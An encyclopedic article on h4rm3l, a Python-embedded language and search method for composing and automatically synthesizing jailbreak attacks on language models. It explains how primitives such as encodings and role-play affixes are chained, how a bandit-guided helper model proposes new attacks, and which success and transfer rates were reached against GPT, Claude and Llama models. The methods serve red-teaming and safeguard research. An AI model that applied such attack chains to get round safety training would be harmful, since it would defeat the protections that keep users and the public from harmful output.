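# Moussa Doumbouya's h4rm3l: a language for composing and synthesizing jailbreaks of language models

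## Doumbouya's earlier work and the jailbreak problem before 2024

h4rm3l is a small programming language for writing jailbreak attacks on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A jailbreak attack is a change to a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. In h4rm3l such an attack is a short program that chains text transformations together, and companion software searches for new programs that work against a chosen model. Moussa Koulako Bala Doumbouya, a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford University, published it in August 2024 with seven Stanford co-authors. Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *H4RM3L*, offered it as a tool for finding weaknesses in models and for developing safeguards against them.

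### Career and work on West African languages

Doumbouya is a Guinean-American engineer who came to research from industry. Doumbouya's curriculum vitae lists a 2008 engineering degree in computer science from the École Supérieure d'Ingénierie en Sciences Appliquées in Fez, Morocco, followed by software jobs in New York and Massachusetts from 2009. The early jobs involved connected vehicles, bibliographic databases and case management for social services. From 2013 to 2018 Doumbouya worked on video analytics at VideoIQ and Avigilon, starting as a cloud developer and ending as manager of an applied deep learning group. That group worked on Appearance Search, which helps an operator find the same person across surveillance recordings. At Apple, in 2018 and 2019, Doumbouya worked on interpretability, looking inside neural networks to learn why an autonomous navigation system fails.

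In 2019 Doumbouya and Lisa Einstein, a former Peace Corps volunteer in Guinea, founded GNCode, an organization for science education and for language technology in West African languages. Doumbouya taught its introductory computer science course for high-school students until 2021, and that year began a doctorate at Stanford under Christopher Manning and Dan Jurafsky, who both co-wrote h4rm3l.

Doumbouya's research papers from these years were motivated by the needs of people whom voice assistants leave out. About 700 million people cannot read, and most of them can use a phone for little more than answering calls. Speech recognition could help, but it needs large sets of labeled recordings, which scarcely exist for the languages that many of these people speak. In *Using Radio Archives for Low-Resource Speech Recognition*, Doumbouya, Einstein and Piech (2021) used radio recordings, which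 are plentiful in Guinea. They sampled 142 hours of audio from the archives of six radio stations, including noise, music and phone-ins, and trained a speech encoder on it, a network that learns the regularities of speech from unlabeled sound. They also recorded 49 speakers saying names, digits and short phone commands in French, Maninka, Pular and Susu, and used these clips, about 10,000 in all, to train a recognizer on top of the encoder.

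The recognizer picked the right utterance out of 105 about 88 percent of the time. An encoder that Facebook had trained on 960 hours of English audiobooks did just as well, though the local recordings were far fewer and noisier. The local recordings helped more in telling Maninka, Pular and Susu apart, with 79 percent accuracy against 65 for Facebook's encoder, but that test used only 84 clips. These were the first speech recognizers for the three languages, which some ten million people speak. They could operate a phone's contact list but little else, since choosing among 105 fixed utterances is far easier than transcribing free speech.

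Doumbouya, Einstein and Piech made the case to a wider readership in *Why AI Needs to Be Able to Understand All the World's Languages*, an opinion piece published in Scientific American on February 1, 2021. It begins with Aissatou, a woman from a Guinean village who could not add the authors' numbers to her phone because she had never gone to school. The authors point out that Siri, Google Assistant and Alexa did not support any African language. They blame commercial priorities, a shortage of data, and the tendency of people with power over technology to speak the same few languages. They also raise a safety concern, that people who come online in an unsupported language lack automated content moderation and other safeguards that speakers of major languages have. They cite Myanmar as a place where unmoderated content deepened social division.

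Doumbouya next worked on translation for Nko, a writing system and literary standard that Soulemana Kanté developed in 1949 for the Manding languages, a largely mutually intelligible group with more than 40 million speakers across West Africa. Nko had no usable machine translation in 2023. In *Machine Translation for Nko*, Doumbouya, Diané and colleagues (2023) built a web tool called Fria||el in which one person translates a sentence and two or three others correct it in turn, offline if the connection drops. Nko experts used it to translate standard test and training texts, and community members donated a further 130,850 parallel segments. The best English-to-Nko system scored 30.83 out of 100 on chrF++, which measures overlap with a reference translation. The authors called the results "quite modest" and emphasized the tool and the data more, releasing both for others to use.

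Doumbouya's personal website (2024) lists AI safety as one of several recent fields of work, along with machine translation, speech recognition and computer science education.

### Safety training, jailbreaks and red-teaming

Pretraining on a vast body of text gives a chatbot's model its general abilities, including unwanted ones, such as giving competent advice on committing a crime. During safety training, developers then use human preferences or feedback from another AI system to adjust the model until it refuses certain kinds of request. The unwanted abilities remain in the model, so a differently worded request can sometimes bring them out.

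Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) defined jailbreak attacks in *Jailbroken*, and h4rm3l later built on their definition. Given a prompt P that asks for something the model has learned to refuse, a jailbreak attack submits a modified prompt P′ to get an on-topic answer to P. Wei and colleagues assume black-box access, meaning the attacker can send prompts and read answers but cannot see the model's weights or training data. Outsiders testing a commercial model such as GPT-4 usually have only this kind of access.

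Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do. AI companies red-team a model before releasing it, then train it against the weaknesses they find. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) noted in *HarmBench* that companies relied on people for this work, and that people cannot explore the full range of situations a model will encounter. This limitation led to interest in automated red-teaming, where a program produces the attacks.

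A tester also needs a set of requests that a model ought to refuse. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced a common one, AdvBench, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They described it as 500 harmful instructions on themes such as cybercrime, misinformation and discrimination; the set in use today holds 520. In some tests, including those in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), researchers send the 520 requests without any attack to see how often a model complies. Other researchers, including the h4rm3l group, draw requests from AdvBench and apply attacks to them. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) list AdvBench among existing collections of requests and warn that many of these contain duplicates or ask for things that no model could deliver.

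### What researchers knew by early 2024

Users had traded jailbreaks on social media since the first release of ChatGPT, and companies had updated their models in response, but in mid-2023 the field still lacked an account of why the attacks worked. Wei and colleagues proposed two causes. The first, competing objectives, arises because a model is trained to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can put the first two objectives in conflict with the third. The second, mismatched generalization, arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may be able to interpret a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse requests in that form. To take a harmless example, a capable model may well be able to read a question about tomorrow's weather with every word spelled backwards, though few of its safety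 training examples would have looked like that.

To test these ideas, they ran 30 methods, including a control that left the prompt unchanged, on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used 32 prompts adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming and sorted the answers by hand into three classes. "Good Bot" meant the model refused, "Bad Bot" meant it gave an on-topic answer to the original request, and "Unclear" covered everything else, such as a model misunderstanding the prompt. An on-topic answer counted as "Bad Bot" even if it was wrong or useless. The h4rm3l paper adopted the same three classes.

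Combining attacks made them much more effective. Three attacks used singly on GPT-4 drew on-topic answers to 22, 25 and 34 percent of the requests, and used together they drew answers to 56 percent. On Claude v1.3, the rates for the same three were 0, 16 and 38 percent alone and 66 percent together, which is more than their sum. Longer combinations reached as high as 94 percent on GPT-4 and 84 percent on Claude, against 3 and 0 percent for the unmodified prompts. This test had only 32 requests, so one answer moves a score by about three points. But the strongest combinations had similar success on a second set of 317 requests that the authors had not seen while designing them, at 93 percent on GPT-4 and 89 percent on Claude.

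The combinations failed, however, on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest of the three models, apparently because it could not follow such complicated prompts. Simple role-play attacks worked better on it than on GPT-4. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack but was vulnerable to other kinds. The best attack therefore depended on the target, and a longer chain of attacks was not always stronger. Wei and colleagues observed that the number of possible combinations of simple attacks is combinatorially large, and suspected that combinations would be the hardest attacks to defend against. They left the automated discovery of jailbreaks as an open question.

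Meanwhile papers on automated attacks were multiplying, and nobody could rank their results. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine different evaluation setups in earlier work, with little overlap in the methods compared. Even a detail such as how much text the model generated before scoring could change a reported success rate by up to 30 percent. HarmBench, which they released in February 2024, fixed these choices. It consists of 510 harmful behaviors, 400 in text and 110 that involve images, with a standard procedure for scoring. The measure is the attack success rate, or ASR. For a behavior *y*, an attack method *g* and a model *f*, it is

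ASR(*y*, *g*, *f*) = (1/*N*) Σ *c*(*f*(*xᵢ*), *y*)

where *x₁* to *x_N* are the test prompts that the method produces, *f*(*xᵢ*) is the model's answer to one of them, and *c* is a classifier that returns 1 if the answer shows the behavior and 0 if it does not. The ASR is thus the share of attempts that succeed. Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defenses. No attack worked well on every model, no defense held against every attack, and larger models were no more robust than small ones.

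JailbreakBench followed within months. Chao and colleagues chose 100 harmful behaviors, a little over half of them new and the rest from AdvBench, HarmBench and a related competition, and paired each with a harmless request on the same topic to catch models that refuse too much. They specified what an attacker may know and do, ran a public leaderboard, and kept a growing repository of attack prompts. They also checked the judges, the classifiers that decide whether an attack has succeeded, against the majority vote of three human experts. A simple rule based on set phrases matched the experts in only 56 percent of 300 cases and marked 64 percent of the harmless ones as jailbreaks. A language model with a suitable prompt matched them in about 91 percent, so an early success rate could depend as much on the judge as on the attack.

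Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) report in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that success rates from HarmBench, JailbreakBench and other tests are still hard to compare, because each test uses its own list of harms, attacks and scoring. Jailbreaks also remain a problem. Across eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, the researchers measured unsafe answers to 11 percent of plain requests and 19 percent of the same requests under attack, although three of the larger models did slightly better under attack.

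HarmBench and JailbreakBench standardized the requests, the scoring and the rules of access. Neither supplied a common notation for the attacks. Chao and colleagues write the attacker's task as a search for a string P such that

JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True

where G is the harmful goal, LLM(P) is the model's answer and JUDGE decides whether the answer meets the goal. What the search returns is a finished prompt for one goal. The method behind it might exist as a description in a paper, as a template with a blank to fill, or as somebody's custom code, and methods in such different forms do not readily join. Take two harmless operations, spelling each word backwards and putting a text into capitals. A person sees at once that one can follow the other. A program that is to try thousands of such sequences needs both in the same form, as functions that take in a text and give back a text.

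Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues objected that existing benchmarks used static or templated prompts while the number of known attacks kept growing. This criticism fits the fixed lists of requests better than JailbreakBench's repository, which accepted new attacks. Wei and colleagues had shown that combined attacks could work better than the individual attacks in them, but Doumbouya and colleagues pointed out that, to their knowledge, nobody had proposed a formal language for writing attacks independently of any particular request and combining them.

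## The h4rm3l language and its search method, August 2024

The name h4rm3l is short for "harm elicitation language". In *Automated Redteaming with h4rm3l, a Language of Jailbreak Attacks*, Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues (2024) observe that many published jailbreaks are functions that turn the text of a request into the text of a prompt for the model. h4rm3l is a domain-specific language (DSL), a language made for one kind of task, in this case writing such functions. It is embedded in Python, so every h4rm3l program is also a Python expression.

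### Attacks as chains of text transformations

The basic unit of the language is a primitive, one text transformation with adjustable settings. A program joins primitives with the word "then". On their project page Doumbouya and colleagues give the general form as

D₁(θ₁).then(D₂(θ₂)) … .then(Dₙ(θₙ))

where each D is a primitive and each θ stands for its settings. The text passes from left to right, and each primitive works on the output of the one before.

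Two made-up primitives, neither of them part of h4rm3l, show how this works. `UpperCase()` puts a text into capitals, and `AddPrefix(...)` puts a fixed phrase in front of it. Given the question "What is the capital of Peru?", the program

`UpperCase().then(AddPrefix("Geography quiz: "))`

returns "Geography quiz: WHAT IS THE CAPITAL OF PERU?" With the two steps swapped, the program

`AddPrefix("Geography quiz: ").then(UpperCase())`

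returns "GEOGRAPHY QUIZ: WHAT IS THE CAPITAL OF PERU?", because the prefix is already there when the capitals step runs. Since order matters, the number of possible programs grows fast. Ten primitives without any settings allow 10 programs of one step, 100 of two steps and 10,000 of four, and every setting multiplies these numbers.

The primitives in the h4rm3l code are called decorators, a term from software design for an object that adds a feature to another object without changing its type. Chaining two decorators produces a third, so a finished chain can become a step in a longer one. All decorators share the "then" function, a random number generator with a fixed seed, and a connection to a helper language model. The seed makes random steps repeatable, so a step that opens the prompt with one of five greetings picked at random will pick the same greeting every time the tester reruns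 the program. The helper model handles tasks that ordinary code does badly, such as translation.

Some of h4rm3l's primitives encode the text, while others translate it, rephrase it in a different style, or frame it as part of a role. Many of these are ready-made versions of attacks from earlier papers. Two further primitives are generic. `RolePlayingDecorator` puts one fixed text before the prompt and another after it. Despite its name, it only adds text, which is all that several published attacks do. `TransformFxDecorator` takes the source code of a Python function and runs it on the prompt. The function can perform any computation, use any Python library and call the helper model.

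`TransformFxDecorator` can therefore express any transformation of one text into another. For this reason, Doumbouya and colleagues call the language complete, meaning that it can represent any jailbreak attack on a black-box model. This completeness comes from Python, and it does not guarantee that a good program is easy to find. It also applies most naturally to attacks that consist of a single rewritten prompt. A function from one text to one text does not capture a conversation in which the attacker adapts each message to the model's last answer.

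h4rm3l can run any Python code, which also creates a risk for the tester because a language model writes that code during a search. Doumbouya and colleagues had no trouble with this in their experiments, but they advise running h4rm3l in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer.

### Keeping the attack apart from the request

A h4rm3l program is separate from the harmful request, which the tester supplies when running it. The toy program above, for example, would work equally well on a question about Peru or Portugal. In a finished attack prompt, the request and the attack are mixed together, so anyone reusing the attack has to work out which words belong to which.

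Keeping them apart lets a tester make fair comparisons by changing only one thing at a time, such as running many programs on the same requests or one program on several models. A Stanford database stores results from Doumbouya and colleagues as a grid of 6 models, 113 attack programs and 50 AdvBench requests, with a 1 where the attack succeeded and a 0 where the model refused. Researchers can use the grid to study a model, an attack or a request.

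The programs are also fairly easy to read. A chain lists its steps in order, so a researcher can delete one and run the rest to see whether it mattered. During the search, the software generated a short description of what an attack was meant to do. A chain is harder to read when one of its steps is a long custom function, because the reader has to understand that code as well.

Doumbouya and colleagues point out that the notation can represent any sequence of text transformations, including ones that call a language model, so it is not specific to jailbreaks.

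### What the search is looking for

Wei and colleagues had chosen their combinations of attacks by hand. With attacks written as programs, a computer can look for combinations itself. This is program synthesis, having a computer write programs that meet a stated goal. The goal here is a high attack success rate (ASR), which for a program *p* is

ASR(*p*) = E[*H*(*x*, *LM*(*p*(*x*)))]

In this formula, *x* is a harmful request from some collection, *p*(*x*) is the prompt the program makes from it, and *LM*(*p*(*x*)) is the target model's answer. *H* is a language model that classifies the answer, returning 1 if it is harmful and 0 otherwise. E is the average over requests. The August 2024 paper writes *H* as a function of the answer alone, but the classifier also needs the request to judge whether the answer is on topic.

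h4rm3l's formula keeps the program fixed and varies the requests, so a high score means the same transformation works on many requests. HarmBench's formula covers one harmful behavior at a time.

The search for the best program has to proceed by trial and error. The target model is a black box, so the searcher cannot inspect it to see which change to a prompt would help. Programs are also built from separate primitives, and replacing one with another can change the success rate a great deal.

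### The search loop

Doumbouya and colleagues use a helper language model to write the trial programs. They use few-shot prompting, which means giving the model a few worked examples in the prompt and asking for more of the same kind, rather than training it for the job. The search starts with a pool of 22 human-designed attacks, written as h4rm3l programs, and then repeats the following steps.

1. The software picks 15 examples from the pool. The helper's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, set this number.
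2. The helper receives the list of primitives and the 15 examples, and proposes 20 new programs.
3. The software discards proposals that are not valid programs.
4. For each valid proposal it draws 5 requests at random from the 520 in AdvBench, transforms them, sends them to the target model and has the classifier judge the answers. The share of harmful answers is the proposal's score.
5. Proposals that score above the pool's average join the pool.

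One round thus takes up to 100 queries to the target model, and 80 rounds take up to 8,000. Because each program is scored on only five requests, its score can take six values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Doumbouya and colleagues chose five requests to speed up the search and accepted rougher estimates.

The entry rule raises the standard over time. Programs never leave the pool, and each new program must score above the current average, so every admission pushes the average up. If the average is 0.1, a program that succeeds on one request out of five gets in. Once the average reaches 0.5, a new program must succeed on three out of five. A program that scored well by luck also stays in the pool.

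The helper model does not change during the search. Only the pool and the record of scores carry over between rounds, and they influence the helper only through the 15 examples it receives. Choosing those examples is therefore the main way to steer the search.

### Three rules for choosing examples

Always picking the 15 highest scorers would keep giving the helper the same few ideas, and it might leave out a program with a mediocre score that contains a step that works very well in another combination. Picking only at random would ignore what the search has already found. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after a gambler who must divide coins between slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that have paid well and machines that are still unfamiliar. A bandit algorithm is a rule for balancing the two.

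Doumbouya and colleagues compared three rules for picking examples from the pool. The baseline, uniform choice, gives every example the same chance. The other two give each example a random weight from a Beta distribution, and the weight determines how likely the software is to pick it. A Beta distribution produces numbers between 0 and 1. Its two parameters, *a* and *b*, set its mean, *a*/(*a* + *b*), and for a given mean, larger parameters keep the numbers closer to it.

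The score rule, which the paper calls "ASR Rewarded Bandits", draws an example's weight from

Beta(λ*ts*, λ*t*(1 − *s*))

where *s* is the example's own score, *t* is the number of the current round and λ is a constant that the tester sets. The mean is *s* in every round. The standard deviation is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/(λ*t* + 1)), which shrinks as the rounds go by. For an example with *s* = 0.8, and with λ = 1, it is √(0.16/2), or about 0.28, in round 1 and √(0.16/11), or about 0.12, in round 10. Early on, the weights are so scattered that a poor example can easily end up with a larger weight than a good one. Later they stay close to the scores. The constant λ controls how quickly this happens. With λ = 0.1, the weights in round 10 are as scattered as they would be in round 1 with λ = 1, because only the product λ*t* enters the formula.

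A weakness of this formula is that the spread depends on the round, not on how much the example has been tested. A program that the helper wrote in round 50, and that the software has tried on five requests, gets as narrow a distribution as one with the same score that has been in the pool since the first round. In the extreme case, a program succeeds on all five requests and its second parameter is zero, which an ordinary Beta distribution does not allow. As *s* approaches 1, the distribution shrinks to the single value 1, which amounts to certainty after only five successes.

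The offspring rule ("Offspring ASR Rewarded Bandits") ignores the example's own score. It uses the scores of the example's offspring, meaning the valid programs that the helper proposed in rounds when the example was among the 15. If those scores are *s₁* to *sₙ*, the weight comes from

Beta(1 + Σ*sᵢ*, 1 + Σ(1 − *sᵢ*))

An example with no offspring yet has Beta(1, 1), under which every weight between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If an example has three offspring with scores of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, the scores add up to 1.8 and their shortfalls from 1 add up to 1.2. This gives Beta(2.8, 2.2), whose mean of 2.8/5 = 0.56 is a little below the offspring's average of 0.6 because the two 1s in the formula pull the estimate toward one half. This effect fades as offspring accumulate, and 30 offspring averaging 0.6 give Beta(19, 13), with a mean of 0.59. The spread here does reflect the amount of evidence,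 since the standard deviation falls from 0.20 with three offspring to under 0.09 with 30.

The offspring formula adapts Thompson sampling, a standard method that an appendix to *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) describes for rewards of 0 or 1. Each option starts with a Beta distribution. A success adds 1 to the distribution's first parameter, and a failure adds 1 to its second. At every turn, the method draws a number from each option's distribution and picks the option with the highest number. Doumbouya and colleagues split fractional scores, so an offspring score of 0.6 counts as 0.6 of a success and 0.4 of a failure. They also use the draws as probabilities for picking 15 examples instead of taking only the top one, so weaker examples still have some chance of being picked late in the search.

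The offspring rule also has a drawback. After each round, all 15 examples receive the scores of all the valid proposals (up to 20), regardless of which examples the helper drew on. A useless example shown with 14 good ones therefore gets the same credit as they do, and can lose it only in later rounds, when it is shown with different examples.

### Comparing the rules on GPT-4o

Doumbouya and colleagues tested all three rules against GPT-4o, which was then OpenAI's newest model. After each round, they averaged the success rates of the 20 most successful attacks so far. All three rules generally found better attacks with more rounds, and both Beta rules beat uniform choice. The score rule was the most efficient, and its top 20 averaged over 80 percent by round 10. The helper had proposed at most 200 programs by then, so the top 20 made up at least a tenth of them. The researchers then used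 the score rule for the other five models in the study. They had compared the rules only on GPT-4o, which turned out to be one of the easier targets, so a different rule might have done better on a more resistant model.

Judging a parent by its descendants has worked well elsewhere. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) describes a search over coding agents, AI programs that write software and, in this case, modify their own code. Each modification creates a new agent, and the search must choose which agent produces the next one. The selection rule also uses Thompson sampling, with a Beta distribution built from the test results of an agent and all its descendants. A factor that grows over time narrows the distribution, much as λ*t* does in h4rm3l's score rule. On two sets of programming tasks, these pooled results had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 with how productive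 an agent's lineage would be in the long run, compared with 0.27 to 0.44 for earlier systems' measures, which were based on an agent's own performance.

Two differences between the searches may explain their opposite results. Each of Wang and colleagues' agents has exactly one parent, so credit for a good descendant goes to the right line, while h4rm3l divides the credit among 15 examples without identifying which one helped. Wang and colleagues' agents also modify their own code, and an agent can be good at programming tasks but bad at improving itself. The helper only imitates a h4rm3l example, so the example's own success may already be a fair guide to how well the imitations will work.

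### What the ready-made primitives contributed

In another test on GPT-4o, the researchers removed the specialized primitives, rewrote the starting attacks using only `RolePlayingDecorator` and `TransformFxDecorator`, and ran the search again. Even after 80 rounds, the top 20 attacks averaged less than 70 percent.

This restriction made good attacks harder to find but did not rule any out, since `TransformFxDecorator` can express everything that the specialized primitives can. A specialized primitive lets the helper add a whole technique to a program by writing one name and a few settings, whereas without one the helper has to write working Python code for the technique each time.

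*LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) offers a harmless example of the same advantage. The system builds a library of reusable functions while it solves programming tasks. Some of these tasks involve editing words, and a function that recognizes vowels helps with them. Once the library contains one, a program can refer to consonants as "not a vowel". A search that had only single letters would have to find the five vowels among 26⁵ possible combinations of letters, or nearly 12 million.

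The h4rm3l search relies heavily on human work. People wrote the primitives and the 22 starting attacks, and Doumbouya and colleagues report that the most successful results were new combinations and settings of human-designed primitives. The helper also wrote some text encodings that were not in the starting examples, though the researchers think an encoding that was in those examples probably inspired them.

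The test does not show which feature of the specialized primitives caused the difference in results. Removing them made the programs longer, gave the helper more chances to make mistakes, and took away names that hint at what each step is for. Doumbouya and colleagues believe that the names matter. For example, they chose `RolePlayingDecorator` to convey the purpose of several known attacks, even though the code only adds text before and after the prompt. In August 2024 they wrote "we find" that careful naming is important for performance. In the version published at ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference, they call this a hypothesis and suggest that a plainer name such as `AffixDecorator` could make the search worse. They did not run the search with different names to test this.

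Experiments on ordinary code give the idea some support. Grand and colleagues found that a language model solved an average of 76 percent of word-editing tasks without a library, but only 53 percent when given library functions with meaningless names such as "fn_42". Adding readable names and short descriptions raised this to 63 percent. The same change helped slightly on tasks that involved reasoning about scenes and made no difference on drawing tasks. Because the names and descriptions were added together, the gain may not come from the names.

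Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, changed only the names in partly written functions and asked four models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, to complete them. Misleading names borrowed from unrelated code lowered scores by 17 to 34 percent. Neutral placeholders such as "var0" had much less effect, ranging from a 6 percent drop to a gain of almost 4 percent. In a separate test, where the surrounding code already gave the answer, changing a name moved accuracy by at most about three percentage points.

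`AffixDecorator` would be an accurate but less suggestive name, so it is closer to a neutral placeholder than to a misleading name. The helper also has up to 15 example programs that show primitives in use. If the findings of Shen and colleagues carry over to h4rm3l, renaming this primitive would probably do the search little harm.

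## What the tests on six models showed, 2024 to 2025

Doumbouya and colleagues ran their search against six models from early 2024: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and the larger Claude 3 Sonnet, and Meta's Llama 3 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The results describe those models, and newer ones would need their own tests.

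The searches produced 15,891 new attacks. Of these, 10,460 came from six runs with the score rule, one for each model. The researchers counted 2,656 of those 10,460, about a quarter, as successful. They give the cutoff for success as an attack success rate (ASR) "between 40% and 100%" in one place and over 40 percent in another. Each attack had been tested on only five requests at this stage, so it needed at least two harmful answers under the first cutoff and three under the second.

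To get more reliable figures, the researchers benchmarked 83 transformations on 50 requests drawn at random from AdvBench. The 83 were 60 synthesized attacks (ten of the highest scorers for each model), the 22 human-designed attacks that the search had started from, and the unchanged prompt. Seventeen of the 22 came from earlier papers, and the researchers wrote the other five.

### Success rates in the benchmark

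Without any attack, GPT-3.5 answered 14 percent of the harmful requests, the two Llama models answered 2 to 4 percent, and the other three models answered none. The best attacks got models to answer far more often.

| Model | Best synthesized attack | Best of the 22 starting attacks | Margin (points) | Margin stated in the paper | Model the best attack was made for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 88% | 84% | 4 | 10 | Claude 3 Haiku |
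| GPT-4o | 94% | 68% | 26 | 50 | Llama 3 70B |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 82% | 40% | 42 | 42 | Claude 3 Haiku |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 44% | 2% | 42 | 42 | Llama 3 8B |
| Llama 3 70B | 90% | 58% | 32 | 32 | Llama 3 70B |
| Llama 3 8B | 74% | 28% | 46 | 46 | Llama 3 8B |

The margins that Doumbouya and colleagues state match their results for individual attacks on four models, but not on the two GPT models. On GPT-4o, the best starting attack was one the researchers wrote themselves. It had a success rate of 68 percent, which leaves a margin of 26 points instead of the stated 50. Leaving out their five handwritten attacks does not explain the difference, because the margin would then be 64 points. On GPT-3.5, the margin is only 4 points, or two requests out of 50, and none of the ten attacks made for that model beat the best starting attack. The synthesized attacks were clearly stronger on five of the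 models, but on GPT-3.5 the starting attacks already worked about as well.

Larger models were not always harder to break. Sonnet resisted better than Haiku, but Llama 3 70B was more vulnerable than Llama 3 8B. The search needed over 60 rounds to bring the average success rate of its top 20 attacks above 80 percent on Sonnet and Llama 3 8B, and fewer than ten on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. On their project page, Doumbouya and colleagues note that one of the text encodings worked better on larger models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. That fits the idea of mismatched generalization from Wei and colleagues, since a model can't answer an encoded request unless it can read it.

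### Transfer between models

Half of the best results in the table came from attacks made for a different model, although the researchers concluded that the most effective attacks on one model rarely worked as well on others. A best result can come from a single attack that happens to suit a model, so averages give a better picture. The next table shows the average success rate, in percent, of each group of ten attacks on each model, calculated from the published results.

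| Attacks made for | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Haiku | Sonnet | Llama 70B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 69 | 29 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 46 | 80 | 17 | 4 | 40 | 5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 52 | 60 | 9 | 20 | 19 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 72 | 74 | 46 | 28 | 1 | 11 |
| Llama 3 70B | 20 | 78 | 3 | 2 | 71 | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 65 | 49 | 16 | 11 | 34 | 54 |

Attacks made for other models succeeded an average of 54 percent of the time on GPT-3.5 and 56 percent on GPT-4o, but only 6 to 21 percent on the remaining four models. Doumbouya and colleagues write that the top attacks on any of the six models transferred well to both GPT models. This is true of most groups of attacks, but those made for Llama 3 70B averaged only 20 percent on GPT-3.5, and those made for GPT-3.5 averaged 29 percent on GPT-4o.

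Transfer between models from the same company was uneven too. Attacks developed against Sonnet had an average success rate of 46 percent on Haiku, while those developed against Haiku averaged 9 percent on Sonnet. In August 2024, Doumbouya and colleagues wrote that attacks on OpenAI and Anthropic models "generally transfer well" to the other model from the same company. In the ICLR 2025 version, they reported only "some transferability", which fits these numbers better.

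These differences are the best argument for running a new search on each model. A tester who tried only the GPT-3.5 attacks on Llama 3 8B would see a 4 percent success rate and might think the model safe, although attacks made for Llama averaged 54 percent. The published list of 83 transformations has the same problem because it is fixed. In August 2024 the researchers called h4rm3l a dynamic benchmark, meaning one that adds new attacks over time, but the list is a static benchmark for any model that the search has not targeted.

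### Longer attacks and similar attacks

Across the 10,460 attacks from the six runs, the average success rate generally rose with the number of primitives in an attack. Doumbouya and colleagues take this as support for Wei and colleagues' hypothesis that combining attacks can make them more successful.

The link between length and success does not show that adding a step to an attack makes it stronger. The search favors examples with high scores, and the helper model writes variations on them, so if a few early successes are long, many of the successful variations will be too. Longer programs may also come from later rounds, when the helper has better examples of every kind. To separate these causes, a researcher would have to add or remove steps while keeping the rest of the program fixed. A 2026 study has since examined whether combining steps helps. Length alone was not enough, since one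 handwritten attack combined three primitives but succeeded on only 18 percent of requests on GPT-3.5 and at most 4 percent on the other models.

The researchers also compared the attacks' source code. They used CodeBERT, a language model trained on code, to turn each program into a list of numbers, and plotted the programs so that similar ones appeared close together. Many attacks on the same model clustered together, and the most common primitives in successful attacks differed from model to model. This agrees with the transfer results, although a cluster can also form because the helper keeps imitating the same examples within a run.

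### Tests of simple defenses

In an appendix, Doumbouya and colleagues tested several defenses on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo, Haiku and some older open models. They used only the plain requests and seven of the human-designed attacks, so the tests do not show how well the defenses would stop synthesized attacks.

One defense tries to detect attacks by their high perplexity, meaning that a language model rates the text as unlikely, but it clearly separated only one of the attacks from ordinary requests. Another has GPT-3.5 rewrite each prompt to bring out the underlying instruction, and a third breaks words into unusual pieces before the model reads them. The last two worked best together, reducing every success rate on Haiku to zero, from as much as 42 percent. But breaking up words alone raised one attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 from 24 to 100 percent.

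The researchers also trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on 10,000 ordinary instructions and 2,000 safety examples, applying attacks to half of each set. The model answered 63 percent of harmful requests even without an attack. They concluded that the attacks in the training data made the model worse at recognizing plain harmful requests. A second model trained on the same examples without the attacks would have been a fairer comparison than the existing chat models, which had much more safety training.

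### How reliable was the classifier?

All these success rates depend on GPT-4, which was prompted to sort answers into the three classes of Wei and colleagues. It receives the original request, the attack program, the transformed prompt and the answer. It needs the program because a model sometimes replies in the same encoding that the attack used, which an ordinary classifier could not interpret. GPT-4 also has to explain why it chose one class and rejected the others. The prompt calls the classes G, B and U because GPT-4 read its own meanings into names such as "Good Bot".

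For the August 2024 version, two of the researchers sorted 100 answers from Haiku and discarded the 7 on which they disagreed. On the remaining 93, the classifier had a precision of 88 percent (the share of answers it called harmful that really were) and a recall of 100 percent (it missed no harmful answers). This was an easy test because it covered a single model, contained only 22 harmful answers and left out the disputed ones. Doumbouya and colleagues had also refined the classifier's prompt on some of the answers they had sorted.

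In a harder test in the ICLR version, the researchers drew 122 answers from a balanced pool that covered all six models and all three classes, and between one and seven people judged each answer. The classifier agreed with the human consensus 78 percent of the time, with 72 percent precision and 76 percent recall. Individual people agreed with the consensus 93 percent of the time, with 91 percent precision and 87 percent recall. The human figures are somewhat inflated because each person's own vote helped form the consensus, and a person who judged an answer alone could not disagree with it. Even so, Doumbouya and colleagues overstate the result in calling the classifier "strongly aligned with human judgment", since more than a quarter of the answers it labeled harmful were not harmful by the human consensus.

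Over a mixed set of answers, false alarms and misses partly cancel out, so with these rates of precision and recall, the classifier would overcount harmful answers by only about 6 percent. They cancel out less for a very successful attack, because the classifier marks few answers as harmless and can therefore miss only a few harmful ones. For the best attack on GPT-4o, it marked 47 of 50 answers as harmful. If 72 percent of those were actually harmful, the success rate would be around 70 percent instead of 94. Precision may well be higher for strong attacks, which could produce clearer answers, but we can't tell from the overall figure.

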